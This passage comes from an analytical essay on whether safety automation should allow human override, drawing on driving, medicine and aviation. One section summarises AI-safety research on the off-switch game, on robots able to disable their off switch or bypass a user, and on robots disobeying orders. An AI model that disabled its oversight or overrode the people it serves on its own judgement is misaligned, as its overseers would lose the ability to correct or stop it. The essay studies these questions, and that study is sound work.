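Now suppose hazards are ten times rarer and nothing else changes. The machine blocks 99 dangerous commands and about 1,000 safe ones per million, so q falls to 0.09. At B = 0.1, the left side is 0.027 and the right side is 0.082, so keeping the override is better. The table gives the total loss per million commands, including losses from missed hazards.

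| Dangerous commands | B | No protection | Hard protection | Soft protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 110 | 317 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 510 | 357 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 101 | 41 |

In the last row, the hard protection does slightly more harm than no protection. The soft protection cuts the loss by more than half because drivers undo most of the machine's mistakes.

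The effect of each factor is easier to see if q is replaced by what it depends on. Let r be the share of commands that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous commands that the machine blocks, and f the share of safe commands that it blocks by mistake. Removing the override is better when

r/(1 − r) × d/f × w/c × A/B > 1.

Whether an override does more harm than good depends on four factors: the odds of danger, the quality of the machine's judgement, the quality of the person's judgement, and the relative harm of the errors. A smaller w/c means people are better at telling right interventions from wrong ones. If hazards become ten times rarer, the machine's false interventions must also fall to about a tenth to justify the same decision.

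*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem for warnings: collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms will come before a real one, even with sensitive detectors and a low false-alarm rate. Widespread use also multiplies errors. According to Carscoops, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA expects that even a 99.9 per cent accurate detector of impaired drivers could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year.

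When a hazard is rare, designers can restrict a hard protection to situations where the blocked command is nearly always a mistake. For example, pilots rarely have a good reason to cut the fuel to the last working engine just after take-off. If nine in ten such commands were mistakes, the odds of danger would be 9 instead of about 0.001, and designers could justify a lockout even with much worse sensors.

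### Weak points in the calculation

Inagaki and Sheridan multiply probabilities because they assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently. When a driver is staying in lane on an empty road, the computer intervenes only if it gets both judgements wrong. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the computer intervenes in 1 case in 10,000 when the errors are independent, but in 1 case in 100 when a single fault causes both. Inagaki and Sheridan regard this double error as negligible, which is reasonable only if the two judgements do not share a sensor or a processor.

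The inequality depends more on whether the person and the machine make the same mistakes. If an iced-up sensor feeds both the protection and the pilots' displays, the pilots see nothing wrong with a false intervention. If c falls from 0.9 to 0.3 for this reason, removing the override becomes better even at B = 0.5. But the designer could keep the override and give the pilots an independent instrument, which might raise c again. An override is most valuable when people can check the machine against something other than its own readings, such as the view of the runway at Bilbao.

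People also change their behaviour in response to the machine. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, note that many studies have found that false alarms make people comply less, although in some simulator studies drivers braked sooner with warnings even when more than 20 per cent were false. If frequent false interventions taught drivers to override the machine every time, w would rise. In the example with B = 0.5, an increase from 0.3 to 0.5 would make removing the override the better choice. But the machine's mistakes would have caused the drivers' habit, so reducing those mistakes would be a better remedy than removing the override.

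A reliable machine can have the opposite effect. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid whose accuracy fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. When the loss was small, participants were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90 per cent accuracy rather than 75 per cent. This suggests that c may be lowest for machines that have long worked well, although reporting a failure without time pressure is different from overriding a car in traffic.

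Drivers can even start giving dangerous commands more often if they stop checking their mirrors because they trust the car to do it. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) argues that such reliance is less likely with emergency systems. A driver who relies on adaptive cruise control gains time to relax or find the way, but automatic emergency braking lasts only seconds, so a driver gains little by relying on it. This is plausible for a driver deciding whether to stay alert during the emergency, but less convincing for habits that form over months, such as following more closely because the car will brake.

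Few of the rates are known precisely. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 studies to estimate how accurate an automated aid must be before people do better with it than without it. They estimated 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 72 per cent. They also found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its rates of hits or false alarms.

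A designer can still vary the inputs to see whether the uncertainty matters. If the true rate of false interventions in the first example could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, the break-even value of B could be anywhere from 1.1 down to 0.11. Removing the override would be better at B = 0.1 across that whole range, but at B = 0.5 the better choice would depend on the true rate, which nobody has measured well enough to decide.

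The inequality also treats each intervention as a single event and an override as having no cost. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a person and a machine that share a goal and can pass control back and forth over many steps. Each of the person's attempts to take over has a cost h, such as the effort of switching attention, and succeeds with probability p. If the machine is not offering to hand over control, an attempt is worthwhile only when having the person in control from the next step onwards would save at least h/p. If the chance of success is one in four, the saving must be at least 4h.

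Banik and Hovakimyan tested their method on simulated systems with known costs, not on people. But the point about p also applies to the inequality: c should count only overrides that work. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the right switches and still could not recover, so a survey of whether pilots would recognise such a fault would greatly overestimate c.

Putting both losses on one scale is the hardest step. A wrongly blocked lane change usually delays the driver by a few seconds, but occasionally the driver is swerving to avoid a lorry. Suppose the loss is 0.001 in 99 of 100 wrongly blocked lane changes and 1 in the remaining one. The average loss is about 0.011, and the emergency accounts for about nine-tenths of it. If drivers push hardest in emergencies, multiplying the average c by the average B underestimates what the override is worth. The designer should multiply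 the two for each kind of case and then average the results.

An average also counts one accident with a hundred deaths the same as a hundred accidents with one death each, regardless of who dies. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One could compare the worst outcomes, which could favour the override where a shared fault might affect a whole fleet at once.

### When a machine should leave the decision to a person

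The inequality sets one rule in advance for every intervention of a given kind. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines a related question in AI safety, which is when a machine that is trying to help a person should let that person stop it. The paper models a robot that aims to benefit a person but is uncertain whether a particular action would. The robot can carry out the action at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off.

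If the person always allows beneficial actions and stops harmful ones, waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately. The decision gives the robot information, because the person presses the switch only when the action would be harmful. This is the case of w = 0 and c = 1 in the inequality, with the robot's action as the intervention.

The result changes when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. For a robot whose beliefs about the benefit follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the advantage of waiting:

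advantage = σ²·s − |μ|·k.

Here s measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its true benefit, and k is the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess. For example, a person might allow an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time, stop an action worth −1 equally often, and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot expects a benefit of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the advantage of waiting is about −0.1, so it should act. With a standard deviation of 2, the advantage is about +0.2, so it should wait. The person's judgement is equally good in both cases, but the robot has more to learn from it in the second because it is less certain of the benefit.

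*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this conclusion with a different model, in which a robot facing a person of limited rationality will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if designers make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, as they might to preserve the off switch, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

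Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption of a normal distribution. They showed that five quantities determine the robot's choice, in the notation above: the chance that the action is beneficial (q), the average benefit if it is (A), the average harm if it is not (B), and the chances that the person decides correctly when it is beneficial (1 − w) and when it is not (c). Their printed formula for comparing acting with waiting contains errors, but the expected values in their proof give the same inequality as above.

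Both papers assume that the person knows whether the action is good. A driver who cannot see a car in the blind spot may override a correct intervention for perfectly sensible reasons. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied such cases with an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code suits either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which, and only the user knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs and 0 if it does not:

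| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. In this example, the best policy sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user because old code can do little harm and the user cannot tell it from new code.

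Garber and colleagues proved that if either the person or the machine knows everything the other knows, that one can safely make the decision alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make it best for the machine to defer less often. Better displays therefore improve the best achievable outcome or leave it unchanged, but they do not always strengthen the case for an override.

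### Disobedience and a wrong model of human aims

A machine that sees many commands from the same person can learn what that person is trying to achieve. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what its owner wants. The owner knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. Over many orders, the second robot can average out these mistakes. It can then recognise an order that does not serve the owner's aims and do something better.

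Milli and colleagues proved that the best such robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the owner never errs. In the long run, the robot obeys only the orders that are right. Its advantage over an obedient robot is eventually largest with the owners who make the most mistakes, but it takes longer to learn from them because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

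The proof depends on the robot having a correct model of what people can want. Suppose a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its model assumes that every passenger prefers either more speed or less. A passenger might order medium speed to arrive soon without feeling sick. Under that model, medium speed is never anyone's best choice, so the car will treat every such order as a mistake, no matter how often the passenger repeats it.

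In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out some of the things people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. This favours including too many possible human aims over too few. A hard protection that blocks every command that doesn't fit its model of what people want will block most reliably when a person is responding to something its designers left out.

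Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any aims in its model would make that order the best choice. With the estimation method they recommend, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with incomplete models and did no lasting harm to the others. An emergency control that blocks a given driver once in ten years could not run this check on that driver alone, so it would have to pool commands from many drivers, whose aims may differ.

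## Warnings, soft protection and hard protection compared

An ideal experiment to measure how often people override right and wrong interventions would expose similar people to the same hazards, let only some of them overrule the machine, and count the harm that people and the machine cause. Hospitals have come close to this with real patients, and car researchers have done it in simulators. Nobody can run such an experiment on airliners, so the argument between Airbus and Boeing relies on accident records, which are much harder to interpret.

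### A near-absolute block on two drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Hospital ordering systems normally warn doctors about the combination, but the systems also warn about so many minor problems that doctors come to ignore the warnings.

Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a stricter design in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. For one group, the system blocked the order, and clinicians who still wanted the drug had to justify it through a deliberately inconvenient procedure. For the other group, a pharmacist intervened, as usual.

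The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) without it. The review board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block so obviously effective that denying it to the other group would be unethical. But after six months the board stopped the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, none of the four was harmed.

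At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have produced the desired response. The block therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders, but it caused four known delays. It did more good than harm if at least 1 in 21 of those orders would have led to something as bad as a delay. The trial cannot show whether this was so, because it did not measure bleeding. It also counted an abandoned order as a success even if the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 of its patients a year still receive both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

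The same researchers ran a companion trial of a milder alert with 1,963 clinicians. The alert, for warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, required a response but let clinicians continue with the order. Clinicians dropped the order after 25 per cent of these alerts, against 28 per cent of the ordinary on-screen warnings, so requiring a response had no measurable benefit. The two trials involved different drugs, so they do not directly compare the block with the milder alert, but the difference in results is probably too large for the drugs alone to explain.

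The hospitals abandoned the block. Afterwards, when a clinician ordered both drugs, a pharmacist called to discuss whether to change the order. This takes a pharmacist's time, but a second person can now ask why the patient needs the drug, which the software could not do.

Other hospitals have kept using hard stops. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of them in 2018 and found that most reported the intended change in clinicians' behaviour. They also found workarounds, additional alerts and delays in care, and urged hospitals to look for such effects. Hard stops are easiest to defend where a delay matters little. Procop and colleagues reported in 2015 that a block on duplicate laboratory tests at the Cleveland Clinic prevented 92 per cent of the repeat orders that triggered it, while an alert that doctors could dismiss prevented 43 per cent. A doctor who needed the repeat could telephone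 the laboratory, and few patients suffer if a second blood test takes a few minutes longer to order.

### Blocked lane changes and automatic braking

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, had ten students drive a simulator at about 80 km/h while answering a simple sum every three seconds, so that they could not give the traffic their full attention. In one scenario, a lane closure forced the students to change lanes while a faster car was in their blind spot. In another, a car cut in front of them and braked hard. Each student met each hazard twice without help, twice with a spoken warning and twice with a system that acted by itself, cancelling the driver's steering in the first scenario and applying the brakes in the second.

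| Collisions in 20 encounters | No help | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the blind spot | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cutting in and braking | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The warning and the automatic action both helped, but the numbers are too small to rank them. All the students drove without help first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. They rated the steering block as no less effective than the warning but significantly less acceptable. They accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning.

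Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. Another possible explanation is surprise. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai found in *Support by Warning or by Action* (2007) that drivers accepted a system that intervened automatically as long as it could not surprise them. A wheel that suddenly stops steering the car is startling, whereas automatic braking resembles what the driver would have done a moment later.

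If people resent being forbidden, the designer has to give them an override, but if they dislike being surprised, a clear signal might be enough. A later simulator experiment supports the second explanation, since drivers accepted a full steering block as readily as a stiffened wheel. The block was also more effective than either the stiffened wheel or a warning, and the stiffened wheel prevented hardly more collisions than the warning did.

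Soft protection depends on how the driver interprets it. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) found that it generally worked, but could fail when drivers were unsure of the situation and reasoned wrongly about it. For example, a driver who feels the wheel stiffen but sees no car in the mirror may conclude that the system is mistaken, even though there is a car in the blind spot.

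Inagaki and Sheridan note that in the experiments of 2007 and 2008 the computer always assessed the traffic and the driver correctly, so an override could hardly be useful. Alzamili (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, added hazards that the system could not detect. When a driver began a dangerous lane change, the wheel became almost ten times as hard to turn for half of the 48 drivers. For the other half, the system disconnected the wheel and kept the car in its lane. Each group met 48 hazards that the system could detect and 48 involving something it could not.

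| Collisions | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable hazard, with a vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Detectable hazard, with the vehicle ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Undetectable hazard, with a vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Undetectable hazard, with the vehicle ahead | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 39 | 43 |

In one scenario, the system correctly stopped the driver from hitting a motorbike in the blind spot, and then the vehicle ahead suddenly stopped. Braking alone could hardly prevent the crash, so the driver had to steer. With soft protection the driver could still do so, but with hard protection turning the wheel had no effect until three seconds after the system had signalled that the first danger was over. Drivers under hard protection were also slower to brake, perhaps because the mismatch between the wheel and the car's direction distracted them.

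The system could not detect half the hazards in the experiment, which is probably a far larger share than on a real road. The collision counts can be reweighted for other proportions. If the system can detect a share x of hazards, hard protection leads to fewer collisions when 3x + 40(1 − x) is less than 7x + 32(1 − x), or when x is above two-thirds. This threshold is rough because it is based on a few dozen simulated crashes, but it implies that better sensors strengthen the case for removing the override.

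*Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Muslim and Itoh, reports a second experiment from the same research programme, this time with improved sensors that could detect every hazard. It involved four groups of ten drivers. There were 27 collisions in 40 encounters without help, 10 with soft protection and none with hard protection. A mixed design, which took over the steering only for vehicles in the blind spot and otherwise stiffened the wheel, had 5. Drivers nevertheless trusted the mixed design significantly more than the hard protection.

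Muslim and Itoh then trained 42 other drivers to use the mixed design, in weekly sessions. Collisions fell from 77 in 168 encounters without help to 26 on the first day with the system, 8 a week later and none in the last session. Training may therefore achieve much of what removing the override does. However, the drivers met the same four types of hazard every week and the study had no untrained group for comparison, so they may have improved only because they got used to the test. Ordinary motorists also rarely get three practice sessions with a safety system they might need once in ten years.

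Regulators have been warier of automatic braking than the students were. Inagaki reported in 2011 that Japanese manufacturers had designed it to reduce the damage in a collision rather than to avoid it, because the authorities feared that drivers would stop paying attention.

### Speed limiters with and without an override

Speed limiters give better evidence of when people use an override in everyday driving. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, fitted 20 cars in England with a system that knew the local speed limit and ignored any demand to exceed it. Seventy-nine people completed the trials, each driving one of the cars for six months with the limiter active for the middle four. Drivers could override the limiter by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. It came back on when they slowed to the limit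 or entered a new speed zone.

The limiter greatly reduced the highest speeds, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers switched it off. Drivers overrode it most on 70 mph roads, which are mainly motorways, followed by 20 and 30 mph zones, where they are most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists. Men overrode it more than women, and younger drivers more than older ones. On motorways, drivers who had said beforehand that they intended to speed also overrode it more than other drivers. Carsten and colleagues conclude that the drivers who would benefit most from the limiter were particularly likely to override it.

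This supports the premise that people use an override in the wrong situations but does not prove it, because the trial recorded when drivers exceeded the limit but not why. Drivers said fast traffic felt riskier with the limiter on, so some may have exceeded the limit to keep up. Their opinion of the system dipped at first, then improved with experience, and more than half said they would approve of fitting it to all new cars.

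Overtaking is the usual reason drivers give for wanting to exceed a limit. Carsten and colleagues tested how speed limiters affect overtaking, using 26 drivers on a simulated rural road. When drivers could override the limiter, they routinely did so to overtake, and overtook as often as they did without it. When they could not override it, they made almost half as many attempts, and successful ones fell by 59 per cent. But the attempts they did make were more dangerous. They followed the car in front more closely before pulling out, cut in more sharply and spent about a second longer in the hatched area where the overtaking lane ended.

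The manoeuvres were riskier, but drivers attempted nearly half as many, so the total risk would rise only if each one became about twice as dangerous. The experiment does not show whether this happened, because it measured distances and times, not crashes.

In *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, Carsten and Tate forecast how many fatal accidents Britain would avoid if every vehicle had a speed limiter. They compared a display that only reminds drivers of the limit, a limiter that drivers can switch on and off, and one they cannot override. They also considered systems that apply lower limits at particular places, such as sharp bends, or in bad weather and heavy traffic.

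| Predicted fall in fatal accidents | Normal limits | Also lower limits at some places | Also adjusted to conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display only | 18% | 19% | 24% |
| Limiter drivers can switch off | 19% | 20% | 32% |
| Limiter without an override | 37% | 39% | 59% |

In the forecast with normal limits, almost all of the limiter's advantage over a display comes from removing the driver's choice. But this result depends heavily on the model, because Carsten and Tate assumed that nobody with a compulsory limiter would ever speed, and used formulas from earlier research to convert lower speeds into fewer accidents. Their calculation cannot include accidents that happen because a driver was unable to accelerate.

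The later British project predicted that limiters would prevent 26 per cent of fatal accidents between 2010 and 2070 if the government made them compulsory, and 10 per cent if it left them to the market. The difference between these figures does not measure the effect of an override, because far more vehicles would have limiters if they were compulsory, and many of the limiters that owners bought voluntarily would only display the limit.

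New York City has tried a compromise in its own vehicles. Drivers can press a button to suspend the speed limiter for 15 seconds, but they cannot switch it off, unlike the speed assistance that EU rules require in new cars. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) covers 270 vehicles. The time they spent more than 11 mph above the speed limit fell by 64 per cent after the city activated the device, and a comparison with similar vehicles without it showed a similar difference. The reduction was about as large in a separate group of 130 vehicles whose drivers habitually sped. Like a truck's speed limiter, the device does not brake, so a vehicle can still exceed the limit downhill or when it enters a slower zone.

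In the city's first, smaller pilot, drivers pressed the button about 600 times in almost 215,000 km, or about once every 360 km, according to Cities Today. Even if each suspension had lasted the full 15 seconds at 80 km/h, they would have covered only 200 km in total, less than 0.1 per cent of the distance. The short override therefore removed very little of the protection. However, city employees in tracked vehicles may use such a button less often than private motorists would, and neither account shows how many of the 600 uses were justified.

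### What the Airbus and Boeing records can settle

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits, while Boeing's 777 has soft ones. According to FlightGlobal, 777 pilots can put damaging loads on the aircraft's structure if that is necessary to save it.

Young and colleagues tried to compare the two approaches by counting accidents that damaged modern Airbus and Boeing airliners beyond repair over about 20 years. They classed nine as directly caused by a mismatch between the crew and the automation, six on Airbus aircraft and three on Boeings. Of the remaining 16, six were on Airbus aircraft and ten on Boeings. They took this as a sign that hard protection causes more problems, but called their analysis coarse because it did not allow for how many aircraft of each type were flying or how often they took off and landed.

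Nine accidents are also too few to show a difference between the manufacturers. If each accident had been equally likely to involve either one, a split of six to three or wider would occur by chance about half the time.

The comparison would fail even with a larger fleet and better statistics, because none of the three Boeings had soft protection. They were two 757s and a 767, which have conventional controls. The 777, which does have soft protection, is in neither list. The Airbus accidents at Bangalore, Strasbourg and Toulouse mainly involved confusion over autopilot or engine modes, which can happen on aircraft without hard limits. The report on the Habsheim crash attributed it mostly to the crew. The only other possible evidence about hard protection comes from Warsaw and from Bilbao, where the stall protection kept the pilots from softening the landing.

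The Warsaw accident involved a different kind of hard protection. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed fast in a rainstorm with a tailwind. Its computers blocked reverse thrust and the panels that reduce the wings' lift until they had confirmed that the aircraft was on the ground. But the wings were still carrying much of the weight and the wheels were skidding on water without turning, so the computers treated the aircraft as still flying. It ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Such locks are meant to prevent accidents like the one in 1991, when reverse thrust deployed on a Boeing 767 in flight over Thailand after its safeguards failed, killing all 223 people on board. Young and colleagues count Warsaw as related to automation and the Thai accident as unrelated, although both involved a lock meant to prevent reverse thrust in flight.

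Their treatment of two other accidents is harder to justify. In 1996, one Boeing 757 crashed off the Dominican Republic after a faulty airspeed indicator confused the crew and the autopilot, and another crashed near Lima after faulty instruments confused the crew. Only the first is in the list of automation-related accidents. Moving the second to that list would change the count to six against four.

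In *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation*, Brennan and Li (2017) examined 188 incident reports that crews had submitted to a NASA database, 94 each for Airbus and Boeing. They could classify the cause in 178. Automation started the problem in 61 Airbus cases and 45 Boeing cases, and mechanical faults did so in 16 and 30 respectively. They found no indication that either the hard or the soft philosophy had itself led crews into error. The study deliberately used equal numbers of reports, so it cannot show how often problems occur per flight, and it covers only incidents that crews chose to report.

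Two of the best-known recent crashes don't help in choosing between hard and soft limits, because the protection was not working in either. In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330. Its computers switched off the stall protection, and a pilot then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer kept the aircraft from flying too slowly, and the aircraft hit a seawall at San Francisco. Brennan and Li describe both crashes as failures to understand what the automation was doing. Pilots who have learned to rely on a protection may be most at risk when it is absent, whether the limit was hard or soft.

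Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward*, found no evidence that either approach is superior, but one of their examples illustrates the danger of soft protection. In February 2009, Continental Flight 3407 slowed too much as it approached Buffalo, New York. The captain repeatedly pulled back on the controls, overriding a device that was correctly pushing the nose down to prevent a stall, and everyone on board died. Banks and colleagues call the aircraft a Boeing, but it was a Bombardier turboprop, so the accident is not evidence about Boeing's design.

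Accident statistics published by Airbus show far fewer losses of control per flight among airliners with flight-envelope protection than among the previous generation. But the newer group includes Boeing's 777 and 787, whose protections pilots can override, so the figures are good evidence for having protection but not for making it impossible to override.

Pilots' opinions are also poor evidence of which design is safer. Brennan and Li cite research in which pilots tended to favour the design of the aircraft they flew, and an older survey in which only Airbus pilots preferred hard limits. Familiarity may have made Airbus pilots more comfortable with hard limits, as it improved drivers' opinion of the speed limiter.

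### China Airlines Flight 006

Supporters and opponents of hard protection both cite a China Airlines flight from February 1985. The Boeing 747 was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one of its four engines lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. After it disengaged, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two minutes. The crew regained control at about 9,000 feet and landed safely in San Francisco, although forces of up to 5 g had torn off much of the tail surfaces.

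*Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999), a trade magazine column, presents two views of the dive. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft design for the US pilots' union, argued that a pilot must be free to exceed the limits in such an emergency, because hitting the ground would do more damage than overstressing the aircraft. John Lauber, then head of an Airbus safety office, replied that an Airbus would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have stopped holding the altitude as the speed fell and lowered the nose to keep the aircraft flying.

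Both arguments could be right, because they concern different moments of the flight. Hard limits could prevent most such dives but make the few that still occur harder to escape. Lauber's reading depends on the protections working before the upset, while Rogers's matters if they fail or if something the design did not account for, such as violent turbulence from another aircraft, throws the aircraft past its limits. The 747 had neither manufacturer's fly-by-wire protection, so the flight does not test one against the other.

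Young and colleagues write that a hard limit would have prevented the recovery. This is less certain than it sounds. An aircraft that pulls n times the force of gravity out of a vertical dive at constant speed v loses a height of

(v²/g) × ln(n/(n − 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 m/s, that is about 3,250 m at 2.5 g and 1,420 m at 5 g. The gentler pull would therefore have needed about 1,830 m, or 6,000 feet, more, and the crew had about 9,000 feet left. The estimate ignores the speed an aircraft gains during a longer pull-out, and the real aircraft was tumbling as well as diving. But it suggests that the crew might have survived without exceeding 2.5 g, if they could have regained control of the aircraft's attitude at the same height.

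As a compromise, Rogers proposed a button on the stick that would allow an extra half a g with one press and another half with a second. Lauber objected that the extra pull could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one, and that nobody had data on which to base the training. He also argued that hard limits help pilots escape terrain. An Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, without fear of stalling, and the computers will find the best climb. He said this loses less height than flying the manoeuvre by hand, and that another 100 feet would have prevented many crashes into terrain. On this argument, hard limits let pilots use more of the aircraft's performance because they do not have to find the limit by feel.

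### A protection that waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots need to fly low and point their aircraft at the ground, so a protection that stepped in early would often get in their way. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has installed in F-16s since 2014 therefore acts only when the aircraft is about to run out of room to escape. It detects this by comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it at any point, for example by holding down a switch on the stick.

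The developers required the system, in strict order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Although avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, ranking it last makes sense because pilots would probably have kept the system switched off if it annoyed them. Acting late also makes false interventions rarer, since a pilot in full command of the aircraft would normally have pulled up by then.

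Many of these accidents happen because a pilot blacks out in a hard turn, and a warning is useless to someone who is unconscious. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft went into a steep dive with its afterburner on. The instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness.

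By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. That count depends on judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious but harder when a disoriented pilot might still have reacted. But the saves happened in real flights, so they are stronger evidence than any simulator result.

The system is a soft protection because pilots can override it, but it works like a hard protection when the pilot is unconscious. For a conscious pilot, the override protects against a wrong terrain map or a failed sensor, and it adds little risk if pilots rarely resist a correct pull-up. This favours late action with an override where the main threat is an operator who has blacked out or is looking elsewhere, but not where the operator may intend harm.

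## Consent and the people who bear the risk

Whether it is permissible to overrule a competent adult depends partly on who would bear the danger and whether they agreed to it, which a sum of expected losses leaves out. An F-16 pilot who overrides a correct automatic pull-up over empty desert risks little besides their own life and the aircraft. An airline pilot who resists a correct automatic intervention also risks the passengers' lives, and a driver who overrides a speed limiter in a town risks the lives of pedestrians.

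When the danger falls on the operator alone, the traditional liberal view is that others may warn and persuade but not compel. John Stuart Mill, who defended this view in *On Liberty* (1859), made an exception for ignorance. If somebody is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they want to cross the river, not fall into it. This justifies stopping a person until they know of the danger, but the decision is then theirs. Soft protection works roughly this way. Hard protection goes further than Mill's exception allows, unless the operator chose it. For example, someone who doesn't trust their judgement after a few drinks may fit an alcohol interlock to their own car to enforce their earlier decision.

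Passengers have agreed to the ordinary risks of the journey and rely on the operator's skill, which they usually cannot check. They have not agreed to let a pilot gamble with their lives or a faulty computer endanger them. A designer can assume little more than that they want to arrive alive, so for passengers the choice between hard and soft protection depends on which is safer.

People outside a vehicle, such as pedestrians, did not choose its journey and gain nothing from it. Their claim to protection is the strongest reason to overrule an operator. It also counts against a control that endangers them when it intervenes wrongly, for example by braking needlessly in front of a motorcyclist.

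### When a machine may refuse an order

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a person should be able to override a machine's refusal. Under these rules, the machine must give its reason for refusing, and the person must have the authority to override it and must accept liability for the result.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
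|---|---|
| The machine cannot do the task | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | No |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency |
| The order is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The order is inefficient | In an emergency |

The scheme from Slavkovik and colleagues treats users and other people differently because of consent. The operator of an industrial robot can accept a risk in a way that a worker standing nearby cannot, so the operator may not accept it on the worker's behalf. They offer the scheme as a sketch, and it has several gaps that show up in difficult cases.

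One of their examples is a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its blind owner across a road because a car is running a red light. They write that the owner should have no choice, although their table lets users override the system when the danger is to themselves. Mill's bridge example resolves the conflict, because the owner doesn't know about the car and would hardly insist on crossing after learning of it.

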